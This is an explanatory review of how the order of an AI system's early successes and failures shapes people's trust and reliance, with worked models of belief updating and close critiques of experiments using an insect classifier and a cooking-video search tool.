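# How early AI successes and failures shape later reliance

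## What an order effect is and how an experiment shows one

People who work with an AI system learn how good it is partly by watching it succeed and fail. Two people can see the same overall record, but one sees the failures in the first hour and the other in the last. An order effect is a difference in judgement or behaviour that comes only from the sequence in which people saw the same cases. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when earlier cases have more influence and a recency effect when later cases do.

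In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people lists of words describing a person, some running from favourable to unfavourable and some the other way. The early words shaped their impressions more, a result that *On Psychology of AI* (2025) cites for the primacy effect. Between 2013 and 2024 several research groups tested whether people follow robots, image classifiers and other automated advisers less after failures at the start than after failures at the end. Some found early errors worse and others found late errors worse, while Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found almost no difference in two experiments with 713 participants in all. The results may conflict partly because the groups did not all measure the same thing, and a few common measures cannot reveal an order effect.

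### Reliance, trust and confidence

Reliance is what a person does with an AI's output, either accepting it or moving their own answer towards it. A trust rating is what the person says about the AI on a questionnaire. The two are often related, but they can differ. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat reliance as behaviour and trust as a state of mind, and note that people also rely on a system to save time, lighten their workload or find out what it can do. A person may therefore use a tool all day despite having a low opinion of it. Pesenti and colleagues add that self-reports often predict behaviour poorly, which is why they recorded both. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesises that the trust a person reports after one problem is related to how readily they switch to the AI's answer on the next.

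Over-reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Calibrated reliance means relying on the AI as much as its actual record warrants. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and a person cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. That person does best to accept every answer if they would be right 60% of the time alone, and to accept none if they would be right 80% of the time alone. Accepting 70% of the answers would give worse results in both cases. An order effect matters in practice when it moves people away from the level of reliance that works best for them.

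The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's. It has an obvious flaw, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe: a person who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on anything. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice. With yes-or-no questions the experimenter can then count how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. With numbers, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

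weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a person guesses that two cities lie 400 km apart, the AI estimates 600 km, and the person settles on 450 km. The person has moved 50 of the 200 km toward the AI's estimate, so the weight on advice is 50/200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes this ratio as the most common measure in research on advice. Values below 0.5 are typical, at least with human advisers. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's.

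The ratio becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the AI's estimate in the example were 404 km and the person moved to 410 km, the weight would be 2.5, which is too large to interpret usefully. If the AI's estimate were exactly 400 km, the ratio would be undefined. Researchers handle this in different ways, and the choice can change the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people revised forecasts after seeing a recommendation from a company's AI or from a personal one. With gaps under five units left out and ratios limited to the range from 0 to 1, the average weight was 0.38 for the company's AI and 0.41 for the personal one. A pooled estimate, which gives more influence to rounds with large gaps, put them at 0.65 and 0.55, which reversed the ranking. The intervals around the pooled figures overlap widely,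 and neither ranking deserves much confidence. Differences of a few hundredths between an early-error group and a late-error group call for the same caution.

Many AI systems also give a confidence score, the probability that their answer is right. The scores are calibrated if they match results, so that about 80 of every 100 answers marked 80% are right. If only 60 are right, the system is overconfident. People can rely on or doubt the scores as well as the answers, and a wrong answer marked 95% discredits both. Scores also make a system's reliability harder to track, because the overall record is no longer enough to judge how far to trust a particular answer. A careful user would keep separate tallies for answers marked 60% and 95%.

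### Two senses of anchoring

Researchers use "anchoring" in two senses. The original comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1974 spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65 and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen 10 estimated 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%. In work on AI, the anchor can be the system's answer to the question, and a person who sees that answer before thinking the problem through may stay too close to it.

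This kind of anchoring depends on the order of information within a single decision, so it would arise even with a system that people used only once. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary of user reviews either before or after the reviews themselves. The summary swayed their ratings more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position.

The other kind of anchoring is on a first impression of the system. A person forms a belief over the first few cases, such as "this thing is unreliable", and later cases may change that belief too little. It takes a series of cases to produce or detect this kind of anchoring. Experiments on early successes and failures are about this kind.

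In the blog essay *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Jason Collins (2025) discusses a study in which Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI was 85% accurate, showed them 15 practice cases chosen to match that figure, and then gave them test cases on which the AI was 58% accurate. People often followed its wrong answers, though less often when they had more time. The researchers called this anchoring on the AI's answer. Collins objects that participants had been given good reason to believe the AI, and that following apparently reliable advice is not a bias merely because the advice turns out to be wrong. His objection seems right, and it applies to order effects too. People followed the AI at least partly because of its record in the practice cases, which was a first impression. Researchers need a standard for how much that impression should have influenced people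 before they can call its influence excessive.

### The counting benchmark

The usual standard is a user who counts right and wrong cases and ignores their order. In its statistical form, the Beta–Binomial model, the user starts with some number of imagined past successes and failures, which stand for whatever they believed beforehand, and adds the real ones as they come:

estimate = (imagined successes + observed successes) / (all imagined cases + all observed cases)

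The formula gives the same result whatever the order of successes and failures. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared 240 people working with a simulated assistant against this model. To measure how many imagined cases each person started with, they asked what the person would believe about the AI's accuracy if its next answer were correct, and if it were wrong. Someone who begins at 50% and would go to 67% after one success is reasoning as if from two imagined cases. Someone who would go only to 55% is reasoning as if from nine, so real experience will change that person's belief far more slowly.

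Suppose an AI is right in 14 of 20 cases. One user sees all the right cases first ("right-first") and another sees all the wrong cases first ("wrong-first"). If both start as though they had already seen one success and one failure, both end up estimating the AI's accuracy at 15/22, or 68%. A more hopeful user, who starts as though they had seen eight successes and two failures, ends at 73% in either order. So people can reasonably form different opinions of the same AI because they started with different expectations, but if its reliability is constant, their opinions should not differ because of the order.

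The two users look very different along the way. The first right answer raises the counting user's estimate from 50% to 67%, while the last wrong answer in the right-first run lowers it only from 71% to 68%. Early cases move the estimate more because the user has little other evidence. But each case has the same weight in the final estimate, one part in 22, so a large early swing is not a sign of primacy.

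An AI's reliability may change, though, because developers update their systems and people bring them different tasks. Recent cases are then better evidence of its present state than old ones and should count for more. A simple rule that does this uses a constant learning rate. After each case, the user moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 100% if the AI was right, or towards 0% if it was wrong. With a rate of 0.2 and a start of 50%, the right-first user ends at about 26% and the wrong-first user at about 96%. This is a recency effect, because the latest case always has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and a case ten steps back only about 2%.

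To model primacy, suppose the first case has a weight of 1 and each later case has 90% of the weight of the one before. The estimate is the share of the total weight that falls on right answers. With these weights, the right-first user ends at about 88% and the wrong-first user at about 47%.

| How the user weighs the 20 cases | Right-first | Wrong-first |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, from one imagined success and one imagined failure | 68% | 68% |
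| Constant learning rate of 0.2, from a start of 50% | 26% | 96% |
| Weights that shrink by a tenth with each case | 88% | 47% |

Whether the recency figures are mistakes depends on whether the AI changed. If it improved after the sixth case, its record since then is 14 out of 14, and a user who restarted the count there would estimate 94%, close to the 96% in the table. If it stayed the same, 96% is far too high. Primacy is harder to justify, because in either case there is no reason to weigh old cases more than new ones unless the early cases were somehow more informative. People might do it anyway, and in psychology, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model allows for both primacy and recency.

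Biswas and colleagues found that their participants changed their beliefs after each case about half as much as they should under the counting model. Slow learning does not necessarily produce an order effect by itself. A user who changes their belief by exactly half as much as the counting user after every case ends at 59% in both orders.

### Three designs

Experimenters have tested for order effects in three main ways. The most direct is to reverse the whole sequence, as in the 20-case example. One group sees the right cases first, another sees the wrong cases first, and everyone judges the AI at the end. If the groups' judgments differ, order alone must have caused the difference, because everything else about the record is the same. A higher final estimate in the right-first group means that early cases weighed more (primacy), and a lower one means that later cases did (recency).

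An experiment can find no order effect even when people weigh cases unequally. If people remember the beginning and end of a session equally well and the middle badly, six errors carry the same total weight whether they come first or last, so the two groups give the same results. Extreme reversals also give people evidence that the AI has changed. There are 38,760 ways to place six errors among 20 cases, and only one puts all six at the end. A participant who sees 14 successes followed by 6 failures has good reason to suspect that something broke, and it is then sensible to give recent cases more weight. Pesenti and colleagues used a milder reversal in their first experiment. Over 40 images, the model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, or fell from 80% to 40%. They also included a group for whom accuracy stayed at 60% throughout, which helps to show whether a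 gap between the other two groups comes from the one with early errors or the one with late errors.

The result depends heavily on when the experimenter asks for the judgement. Suppose the experimenter asks for an estimate after every five of the 20 cases and averages the four answers. The right-first counting user gives 86%, 92%, 88% and 68%, an average of 83%. The wrong-first counting user gives 14%, 42%, 59% and 68%, an average of 46%. The averages differ by 37 points even though both users weigh every case equally and agree at the end. The right-first average is higher because those users spent most of the session looking at a better record, and they were right to rate it higher at the time. A session average can therefore describe how people felt while using the system, but it cannot prove primacy.

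*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which two groups reviewed the same 40 labelled photographs of insects and other arthropods, one group in the reverse order of the other. The labels were right on 19 photographs and wrong on 21, and participants rated their trust after every five. One of the main comparisons uses the mean of those eight ratings, but that mean would differ between the groups even if everyone had tracked the system's accuracy perfectly. The participants' estimates of the system's accuracy after the last photograph are a better test, because by then both groups had seen the same cases. The study also depended on people's ability to spot a wrong label. Someone who misses an error counts it as a success, so the two orders may look much the same to that person.

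A second design isolates the weight of a single failure by keeping the run of cases fixed and moving one error from the start to the middle or the end. Under the three rules in the table, changing one right answer to a wrong one lowers the counting user's final estimate by 4.5 points wherever the error falls. With the constant learning rate, it lowers the estimate by 0.3 points in first place and 20 points in last place; with the shrinking weights, it lowers it by about 11 points in first place and 1.5 in last. Testing enough positions can therefore trace the whole curve of weights, including a curve that is high at both ends. The drawback is a weak signal, since a single error among many successes may barely affect reliance unless it is a striking one. The averaging problem also returns in another form, because an early error is followed by more cases in which it can lower reliance. Mean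 reliance over all cases will therefore make an early error look worse than a late one, even if people recover quickly. A fair comparison uses the same number of cases after each error, or only reliance at the end.

The third design changes only the early cases and then gives every group the same final block of cases, called a common test phase. The experimenter can then compare the groups case by case, including how often each accepts the same wrong answer, and can see whether an effect lasts. Suppose the right-first and wrong-first users of the 20-case example go on to see the same ten additional cases. The 70-point gap left by the constant learning rate shrinks to about 8 points, while the 41-point gap left by the shrinking weights falls only to 38. An experimenter who stopped at case 20 would report the 70-point recency effect as the larger of the two, although it nearly vanishes over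 the next ten cases.

A gap between groups in the common test phase is an order effect if their beginnings contained the same cases in different orders, because a counting user would enter that phase with the same estimate either way. If one beginning was simply better than the other, a counting user should carry some of the difference forward. The second experiment of Pesenti and colleagues was of this second kind. In the first session the model was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of 40 images, depending on the group, and in the second it was right on 60% of 40 images that were the same for all groups. A user who pooled both sessions would finish with an estimate of about 50% after the poor beginning and 70% after the good one, without giving early cases any extra weight. But the researchers told participants that the model had been updated between the sessions, and a user who took that to mean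 a new model should have started afresh and shown no gap. Both reactions are reasonable, so the experiment tests whether a first impression survives an announced update, and a gap would count as primacy only if it were larger than pooling the sessions would produce.

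## An insect classifier judged by experts and novices

Nourani and colleagues reversed an entire sequence of cases in an online study of people who could judge the AI's answers and people who mostly could not. The study took about 20 minutes. They recruited 116 people and analysed 111, after dropping five for data errors or inattentive answers. The 55 experienced participants were students and practitioners in entomology (the study of insects) or related fields, with at least a year of university coursework. The 56 novices were university students, mostly in computing.

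The classifier was simulated. An entomologist on the team photographed 40 insects and other arthropods, wrote a label for each, and highlighted the parts of the picture she would use to identify the animal. The team made 21 of the labels wrong, which gave the system an accuracy of 47.5%. For instance, they labelled a metalmark butterfly "brown argus butterfly". They included some animals that were easy to recognise, such as a desert tarantula, so that novices would have a chance of catching some of the errors.

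The right-first group saw the 19 correct labels and then the 21 wrong ones, and the wrong-first group saw them in the opposite order. For each photograph, participants rated whether the highlighting was appropriate and how confident they were that the label was right, without learning the true answer. After every five photographs, they rated their trust from 1 to 7. At the end, they estimated the classifier's accuracy as a percentage, filled in a trust questionnaire and described in their own words how their trust had changed.

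### The results

The researchers predicted that order would affect only the experienced participants, and on most measures it did. The table gives F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the spread of answers within them. With this many participants, a value above about 3.9 is significant at the 5% level. The last column gives the interaction, which tests whether the effect of order depended on expertise.

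| Measure | Expertise | Order | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight trust ratings | 39.07 | 17.66 | 26.14 |
| Change from first to last trust rating | 17.58 | 39.02 | 39.02 |
| Error in estimated accuracy | 76.88 | 14.48 | 13.13 |
| Final trust questionnaire | 87.84 | 3.75 (p = 0.055) | 2.10 (p = 0.149) |

Every value in the first three rows has p < 0.001, as does the effect of expertise on the questionnaire. The experienced wrong-first group trusted the system less on average than any other group. Trust changed most in the experienced right-first group, where it fell. It rose slightly in the experienced wrong-first group but stayed low. Novices trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy in both orders.

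The paper shows the group means only in charts, but the F values allow a rough estimate of the size of the effects. If the four groups are treated as equal in size (they had 28, 28, 28 and 27 members), the two orders produced average trust ratings about 1.8 standard deviations apart among experienced participants. Among novices the gap was less than 0.2 and, if anything, in the opposite direction. The repeated 39.02 in the second row looks like a copying error, but it may be genuine, because this design gives two equal values when order makes no difference at one level of expertise.

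### What a counting user would have done

Average trust has the weakness described in the previous section, and here we can calculate its size. Someone who started with no opinion and counted right and wrong labels would have estimated the system's accuracy as follows at the eight points when the researchers asked for a rating.

| Photographs seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | Average |
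|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 54% | 47.5% | 80% |
| Wrong-first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% | 47.5% | 17% |

Average trust differs by 63 points between the two orders, even though this person weights every label equally and finishes at 47.5% in both. If the count starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure, the gap is still 54 points (75% against 21%). So people who counted perfectly would also have shown a large difference in average trust.

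The change in trust is somewhat better evidence, although the significance test on it is not. The researchers subtracted the first rating from the last. For someone who simply counted the system's right and wrong answers, the estimate would fall by 52.5 points in the right-first order and rise by 47.5 in the wrong-first order, so a test would find a difference between the two changes however well people had tracked the system. The sizes of the changes are more informative because they should be nearly equal. Among experienced participants, trust fell a long way in the right-first order but barely recovered in the wrong-first order. Slow learning alone would not produce that imbalance. If a person started at 50% and learned as slowly as the participants in Biswas and colleagues' study, their trust would fall by 19 points in the right-first order and rise by 17 in the wrong-first order.

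The weak recovery could still occur without bias, because trust need not rise in a straight line with accuracy. An entomologist has little use for a classifier that is wrong more often than right, and might reasonably rate their trust in it as 2 out of 7 at both 0% and 47.5% accuracy. People with that attitude who tracked accuracy perfectly would show a steep fall in trust in one order and almost no rise in the other.

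The final accuracy estimate avoids both problems because it had a correct answer that was the same for everyone. An expert who thinks a 47.5% classifier is worthless can still say it was right about half the time. The experienced right-first participants gave higher estimates than the experienced wrong-first participants, by roughly 1.4 standard deviations on the same rough calculation. For novices the gap was close to zero. Giving more weight to recent labels would have produced the opposite gap. A user with the constant learning rate of 0.2 would have finished at about 1% after the right-first order and 99% after the wrong-first order. So for the experienced participants, the early labels did weigh more than the late ones.

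That conclusion rests on one accuracy estimate from each of 55 people, and two things weaken it a little. First, order had no significant effect on the final questionnaire, which also came after the last photograph. Questionnaire scores differed between the two orders by at most about 0.6 standard deviations at either level of expertise. This may only mean that experts had low trust in a poor system in either order, but the accuracy estimate still has little support from the other measure taken at the same point. Second, the repeated trust ratings could have added to the effect. Participants in the wrong-first order rated the system four times before seeing a correct label, and people who have recorded a low opinion may be reluctant to abandon it. Nourani and colleagues note that asking for trust ratings can influence the answers.

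### What the experienced participants wrote

The free-text answers make primacy more plausible and give some idea of how it arose. In the right-first group, 21 of 28 experienced participants wrote that their trust had started high and then fallen, as would be expected of users who kept count of correct and incorrect labels. In the wrong-first group, only 8 of 27 described a rise in trust. Another 11 said they had not trusted the system at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the last 19 labels were all correct.

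One participant noticed the improvement but refused to give the system credit for it, because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". Another, who wrote "I only became surer that my distrust was the appropriate response", may have reacted differently and stopped recognising the later successes. A suspicious expert could easily doubt a correct label on a hard photograph. If that happened often, the early cases changed how people judged the later ones as well as how much weight they gave them. Participants' confidence ratings for each label could show whether wrong-first experts doubted more of the correct labels, but the paper does not report them.

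The five people whose trust went down may have begun with high expectations. The researchers took the first trust rating after five photographs, so they did not record what anyone expected before starting. A person who expected 80% accuracy and ended up believing it was 50% would have lost trust, even if the system had improved since the twenty-first photograph.

### Why order made no difference to novices

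Order can only affect people who notice that some answers are wrong. A novice who recognises one wrong label in ten and takes everything else to be correct would count about 2 errors in 40 and put the system's accuracy at 95%. The novice's running estimate, averaged over the eight ratings, would be 98% in the right-first order and 92% in the wrong-first order, so the 63-point gap would shrink to 6 points. Poor detection is therefore enough to explain novices' high trust, inflated estimates of accuracy and lack of a visible order effect, even if they weigh early and late cases the same way experts do.

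The explanations probably made the system's errors harder to detect. The instructions told participants to consult the highlighting when they did not know the animal, and the highlighting always came from the entomologist, even when the label was wrong. A novice who used it to check whether the system had based its label on sensible parts of the butterfly would therefore always conclude that it had.

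Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices may have differed from the experts because they could not identify errors, and that novices who could judge the errors might behave like the experts. They did not measure how many errors each group caught, and they could not assign expertise at random. The novices mostly studied computing, so they may have had different expectations of image classifiers as well as less knowledge of insects. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) add that comparing experts with novices treats knowledge as all or nothing when it comes in degrees, and that people judge their own expertise badly. The same paper describes a kitchen-video assistant whose mistakes people could check by watching the clips, and there order did affect people without specialist training.

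Later work with a language model supports the idea that people need some way to see errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with an assistant, and then answer again. The researchers had prompted the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues varied how often the assistant was right, not the order of its successes and failures. But if people cannot tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, changing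 the order of successes and failures in a mixed record is unlikely to affect them much.

The conversations about the assistant's record mostly concerned questions people already felt sure of. In the experiment with feedback, which had 123 students, their average confidence before those conversations was 91%. Half of their answers were wrong by design, so feeling sure is a poor substitute for being able to check.

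People without feedback react to whether the adviser agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three experiments in which people with no information about a model's performance adjusted their reliance according to how much it agreed with them on the cases where they were most confident. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports something similar for advisers in general. When participants got no feedback, their trust ratings followed the adviser's agreement with them rather than its accuracy, although accuracy still had some effect on how much their confidence changed.

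This suggests that order effects depend on when people notice disagreements with the AI, whether or not the AI is at fault, rather than on expertise itself. For an entomologist, most disagreements are real errors, so reversing the order of the AI's errors also reverses the order of the disagreements. A novice has few firm opinions about metalmark butterflies and so has little basis for disagreeing. If this is right, novices should show an order effect if they are told the correct label after each photograph. They should also show one without feedback if the labels that look wrong to them are concentrated at the beginning or the end. The insect experiment tested neither prediction.

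### How far the result carries

Because the order was as extreme as possible, people had reason to suspect that the system had changed and to favour recent cases. The experienced participants' estimates showed primacy anyway, which makes the result more striking. But the design doesn't show how strong the effect would be in an ordinary, uneven mixture of correct and wrong labels. The wrong-first group saw no correct label until more than half of the session was over, and by then some people had given up on the system. The milder reversal of Pesenti and colleagues, in which neither half was entirely wrong, had only a small effect.

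A classifier that is right 47.5% of the time does far better than guessing among a large number of species, so a novice who knows nothing about insects could do well to accept its labels. An entomologist who can identify most of the animals should ignore the labels, whatever the order of the system's successes and failures. Underestimating the system would do her almost no harm, and the experiment cannot show whether she would also underestimate one good enough to help her. A more accurate system would also make fewer errors, so their position could have less effect, though each error might be more surprising.

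Participants never had to decide whether to use a label, so the experiment shows an order effect on beliefs about accuracy, and perhaps on trust, but does not measure reliance. It also has no common test phase, so it cannot show whether the wrong-first experts would have changed their minds after another 40 photographs. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing new users a mixture of correct and incorrect examples, but they compared only the two extreme orders and say the idea needs further research.

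## A kitchen-video assistant that shows its strengths or its weaknesses first

The insect experiment measured what people believed about a classifier, and its novices had little chance of catching the errors. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by the same research group in which students made decisions using a tool that searched cooking videos. They could open any video to check a search result. Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes than those who saw its weaknesses first, but they had a better idea of what it could do, while the other group underrated it.

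Two other publications describe the same experiment, so all three rest on one set of data. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the same F values as the 2021 paper, with the 106 degrees of freedom expected from 110 people in four groups, although it reads like a pilot study and gives its sample as 114. In 2022, Nourani and colleagues repeated the results in their article on user backgrounds and added a theory.

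### The tool and the nine kitchen rules

The researchers trained a model to recognise activities in an existing collection of cooking videos. A neural network labelled each frame, and a second, probabilistic layer refined the labels using earlier frames. Users searched by choosing an action, an object and a location, such as peeling, onion and any location. For that search, the tool sorted 30 videos into 10 where the model had found the activity and 20 where it had not.

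The students had to check for an imaginary restaurant owner whether her staff had followed nine rules during one working week, such as "Employees must not use pineapples more than 3 days a week". Four rules concerned things the model recognised reliably, and four concerned things it often got wrong. The ninth, about washing hands on entering the kitchen, was an attention check. Any kitchen might be expected to follow it, but in the videos the staff sometimes did not.

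The model's weaknesses could mislead a student in two ways. If it mistook something else for pineapple, its matches might cover four days, and the staff would appear to have broken a rule they had kept. If it missed the only video in which somebody broke a rule, the student might conclude that everyone had followed it. Students could catch either error by watching the videos, and they had no time limit.

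The strengths-first group saw a list with the four rules about strengths at the top, the attention check in the middle and the four rules about weaknesses at the bottom. The weaknesses-first group saw the same list with the two sets of rules swapped. Some students in each group could also see explanations, which showed the video segments the model had used, the three combinations of action, object and location it rated most likely in a segment, and its confidence in each separate action, object or location it had detected there. The others had only the video player. Of 116 students recruited, 110 passed the attention check: 57 strengths-first (28 with explanations) and 53 weaknesses-first (26 with explanations). They spent about 20 minutes on the rules.

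Afterwards the researchers tried to measure each student's mental model, meaning their beliefs about what the AI does well, what it does badly and why. Students estimated how accurately the AI detected each of nine items, such as carrots or pineapples, and marked their confidence in each estimate as low or high. They also predicted whether the AI would match each of 12 still frames to a given search.

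### The double result

The table gives the F statistics for the main effects. Values above about 3.9 are significant at the 5% level, as in the insect experiment.

| Measure | Effect of order | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rules judged wrongly | Fewer mistakes when weaknesses came first (6.55) | Not significant |
| Time on the task | Not significant | Not significant |
| Searches per rule | Not significant | Fewer searches (4.94) |
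| Estimated accuracy on the model's strengths | Lower when weaknesses came first (6.24) | Not significant |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower when weaknesses came first (3.94) | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy on the model's weaknesses | Not significant | Not significant |
| Correct predictions about the 12 frames | Not significant | Not significant |
| Confidence in those predictions | Lower when weaknesses came first, but only without explanations | Higher (4.12) |

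The group means appear only in charts, but the F values again give a rough estimate of the effect sizes. Participants who saw the assistant's strengths first and those who saw its weaknesses first differed by about half a standard deviation in mistakes and in estimates of the model's strengths. The gap in estimated accuracy among experienced participants in the insect experiment was nearly three times as large.

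Nourani and colleagues tested nine measures on all the students and mention no correction for the number of tests. The two main results have p-values of about 0.012 and 0.014, so neither would pass a strict correction for nine tests, which would require 0.0056. But the researchers had predicted that early weaknesses would lower reliance and that early strengths would improve people's mental models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The result for confidence in the estimates is much weaker, since its F of 3.94 only just reaches significance even without a correction.

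### Why neither order gives better calibration

A well-calibrated user of this tool would judge each kind of search separately, accepting the results for carrots and opening the videos for pineapples. The experiment seems to have pushed people towards either trusting everything, which is right for carrots, or distrusting everything, which is right for pineapples. Which attitude leads to fewer mistakes depends on the mixture of rules.

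In this invented example, accepting the tool's results gives the right verdict on 95% of rules about its strengths and 40% of rules about its weaknesses, while watching the videos gives the right verdict on 85% of either kind. The table shows how many of eight rules each kind of user would judge correctly on average.

| User | Four strengths, four weaknesses | Seven strengths, one weakness |
|---|---|---|
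| Accepts everything | 5.4 | 7.05 |
| Checks everything | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Accepts on strengths, checks on weaknesses | 7.2 | 7.5 |

With the researchers' half-and-half mixture, the suspicious user does much better than the trusting one. If the tool had failed on only one rule in eight, the trusting user would have done slightly better. The selective user does best in both cases. So the weaknesses-first group's lower error rate shows at most that suspicion helps when the AI is wrong about half of what people ask and they can look up the answer themselves. It doesn't show that early errors teach people to rely on an AI appropriately. The error rate also doesn't count the effort people spend on unnecessary checking.

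### Was it over-reliance?

The researchers attribute the strengths-first group's extra mistakes to over-reliance, but they did not measure it directly. They counted students' wrong verdicts on the rules without recording whether the tool's results had pointed to those verdicts. If over-reliance was the cause, the extra mistakes should be on the four rules about weaknesses. The published figures combine all the rules, so readers cannot check this.

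Fatigue could produce the same pattern. The strengths-first group reached the hard rules at the end of an unsupervised online session done for course credit, while the weaknesses-first group reached them fresh. A tired student might stop after one search and answer carelessly, whatever they thought of the tool. Practice would have the opposite effect, because the strengths-first group had used the tool more before reaching the hard rules, and it isn't clear which effect was stronger. The experiment had no group that judged the rules in both orders without the model's help, a comparison that would have settled the question.

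The behavioural records give the over-reliance account little support. Students who accept results without checking them should finish sooner, but the two groups spent similar amounts of time and made similar numbers of searches per rule. However, time is a noisy measure when people work at home, and the number of searches only measures how often students consulted the tool. The number of videos each student opened would be a better measure of checking, but the researchers do not report it.

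The other evidence is that students who saw the assistant's strengths first said they had used the explanations more. This is hard to interpret, because someone who clicks on the highlighted segment and watches it is checking the model's work, which is close to the opposite of over-reliance. The test (F = 4.76) also overstates the evidence. The 54 students with explanations each rated three kinds of explanation, but the test treated the 162 ratings as if they came from 162 different people. A correlation of only 0.1 between each student's three ratings would make the difference non-significant.

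### How much the strengths-first group knew

The claim that seeing strengths first gives users a better mental model also needs qualifying. It rests on students' estimates of the tool's accuracy on its strengths. The true accuracy was above 92% for each of these, so anyone with a generally favourable opinion of the tool would score well. A student who answered 90% for everything would appear to know the tool's accuracy on carrots without having learned anything about carrots in particular.

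Such a student would overestimate the tool's accuracy on its weaknesses, but the groups did not differ significantly on this. The researchers doubt that the comparison worked. Most searches gave a short list of matches and a long list of other videos, so students could find false matches fairly easily but would rarely find the videos that the model had missed. The scoring also ignored missed videos, since it counted only the share of the model's matches that were right. If ten videos showed an activity and the model found only two of them, it would score 100% as long as it made no false matches. A student who noticed the other eight and gave a low estimate would count as having underrated the model.

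The strengths-first group did no better at the predictions about the 12 frames, which required more specific knowledge. Students with and without explanations both got about 60% right, or roughly 7 out of 12, where guessing would give 6. Seeing the tool's strengths first seems to have given people a higher and perhaps more accurate opinion of what it did well, but not to have helped them predict what it would do in a particular case.

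The estimates do support primacy in one respect. The weaknesses-first students rated the tool's strengths lower than the other group did, even though they had just finished the rules about those strengths when they filled in the questionnaire. If recent cases had influenced them more than early ones, they should have rated the strengths higher.

### Different students saw different evidence

In the insect experiment everyone saw the same 40 photographs, but here students chose their own searches and decided which videos to open. Pesenti and colleagues note this as a difference from the tasks that interest them. The students could also take the rules in any order. To get them to follow the intended order, the researchers relied on a tutorial video and on having seen people start at the top of the list in pilot tests.

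This freedom makes the experiment more like ordinary use of an AI, but it complicates the comparison with a counting user. Suppose two students search for pineapple and get eight matches, three of them false. One opens no videos and counts eight successes, while the other opens all eight and counts five successes and three failures. Both have counted faithfully, but they end with different opinions. If early successes lead people to open fewer videos, they will miss later errors and keep a high opinion of the assistant, even though they weigh every case they notice equally. This would still be an order effect, but it would come from which videos people opened, not from how they weighed what they saw. To prevent it, a designer would have to get people to keep checking, and telling them to weigh early and late cases equally would not help.

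The experiment also confounds order with content, because the two groups started with different rules, and those rules differed in more than whether the model could handle them. Some may have needed more searches or been harder to judge by eye. The groups also ended with different rules, so there was no common test of how they relied on the tool. Only the questionnaires were the same for everyone, and these collected opinions and predictions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the strengths-first students would have kept making more mistakes with a new set of rules or become more careful after seeing the weaknesses.

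### What the explanations changed

Nourani and colleagues expected explanations to reduce the effect of first impressions and improve students' verdicts and mental models. But students with explanations made about as many mistakes as students without them, and their estimates of the model's accuracy were no better. The gap between the two orders was also not significantly smaller with explanations.

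Explanations reduced the number of searches per rule. The highlighted video segments were the most popular kind of explanation, ahead of the model's confidence scores, and may have saved people from repeating a search by showing them where to look. But the students with explanations did not finish significantly faster.

Explanations also made students more confident in their predictions about the 12 frames, but not more accurate. The increase in confidence was clearest in the weaknesses-first group (p < 0.01). Without explanations, students who saw the tool's failures first were less sure of their predictions than those who saw its successes first. With explanations, that difference disappeared, although students understood the model no better. People who start with bad experiences may at least be aware that they don't understand the system, and explanations of this kind may take that awareness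 away.

In the conclusion of the 2022 article, however, Nourani and colleagues write that explanations reduced over-reliance among people who had seen the tool succeed early, and helped them form more accurate mental models. They report no such effect in their results, which are the better guide, and they write in their discussion that explanations alone cannot overcome a strong first impression.

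*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study with a previous version of the tool, shows that explanations can help in other conditions. In it, 160 online workers answered 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from an AI that was right on 16 of the 20 questions. Depending on the group, these answers came with accurate explanations, deliberately inaccurate ones or none. Everyone learned the correct answer after each question, and the researchers recorded how often the workers agreed with the AI.

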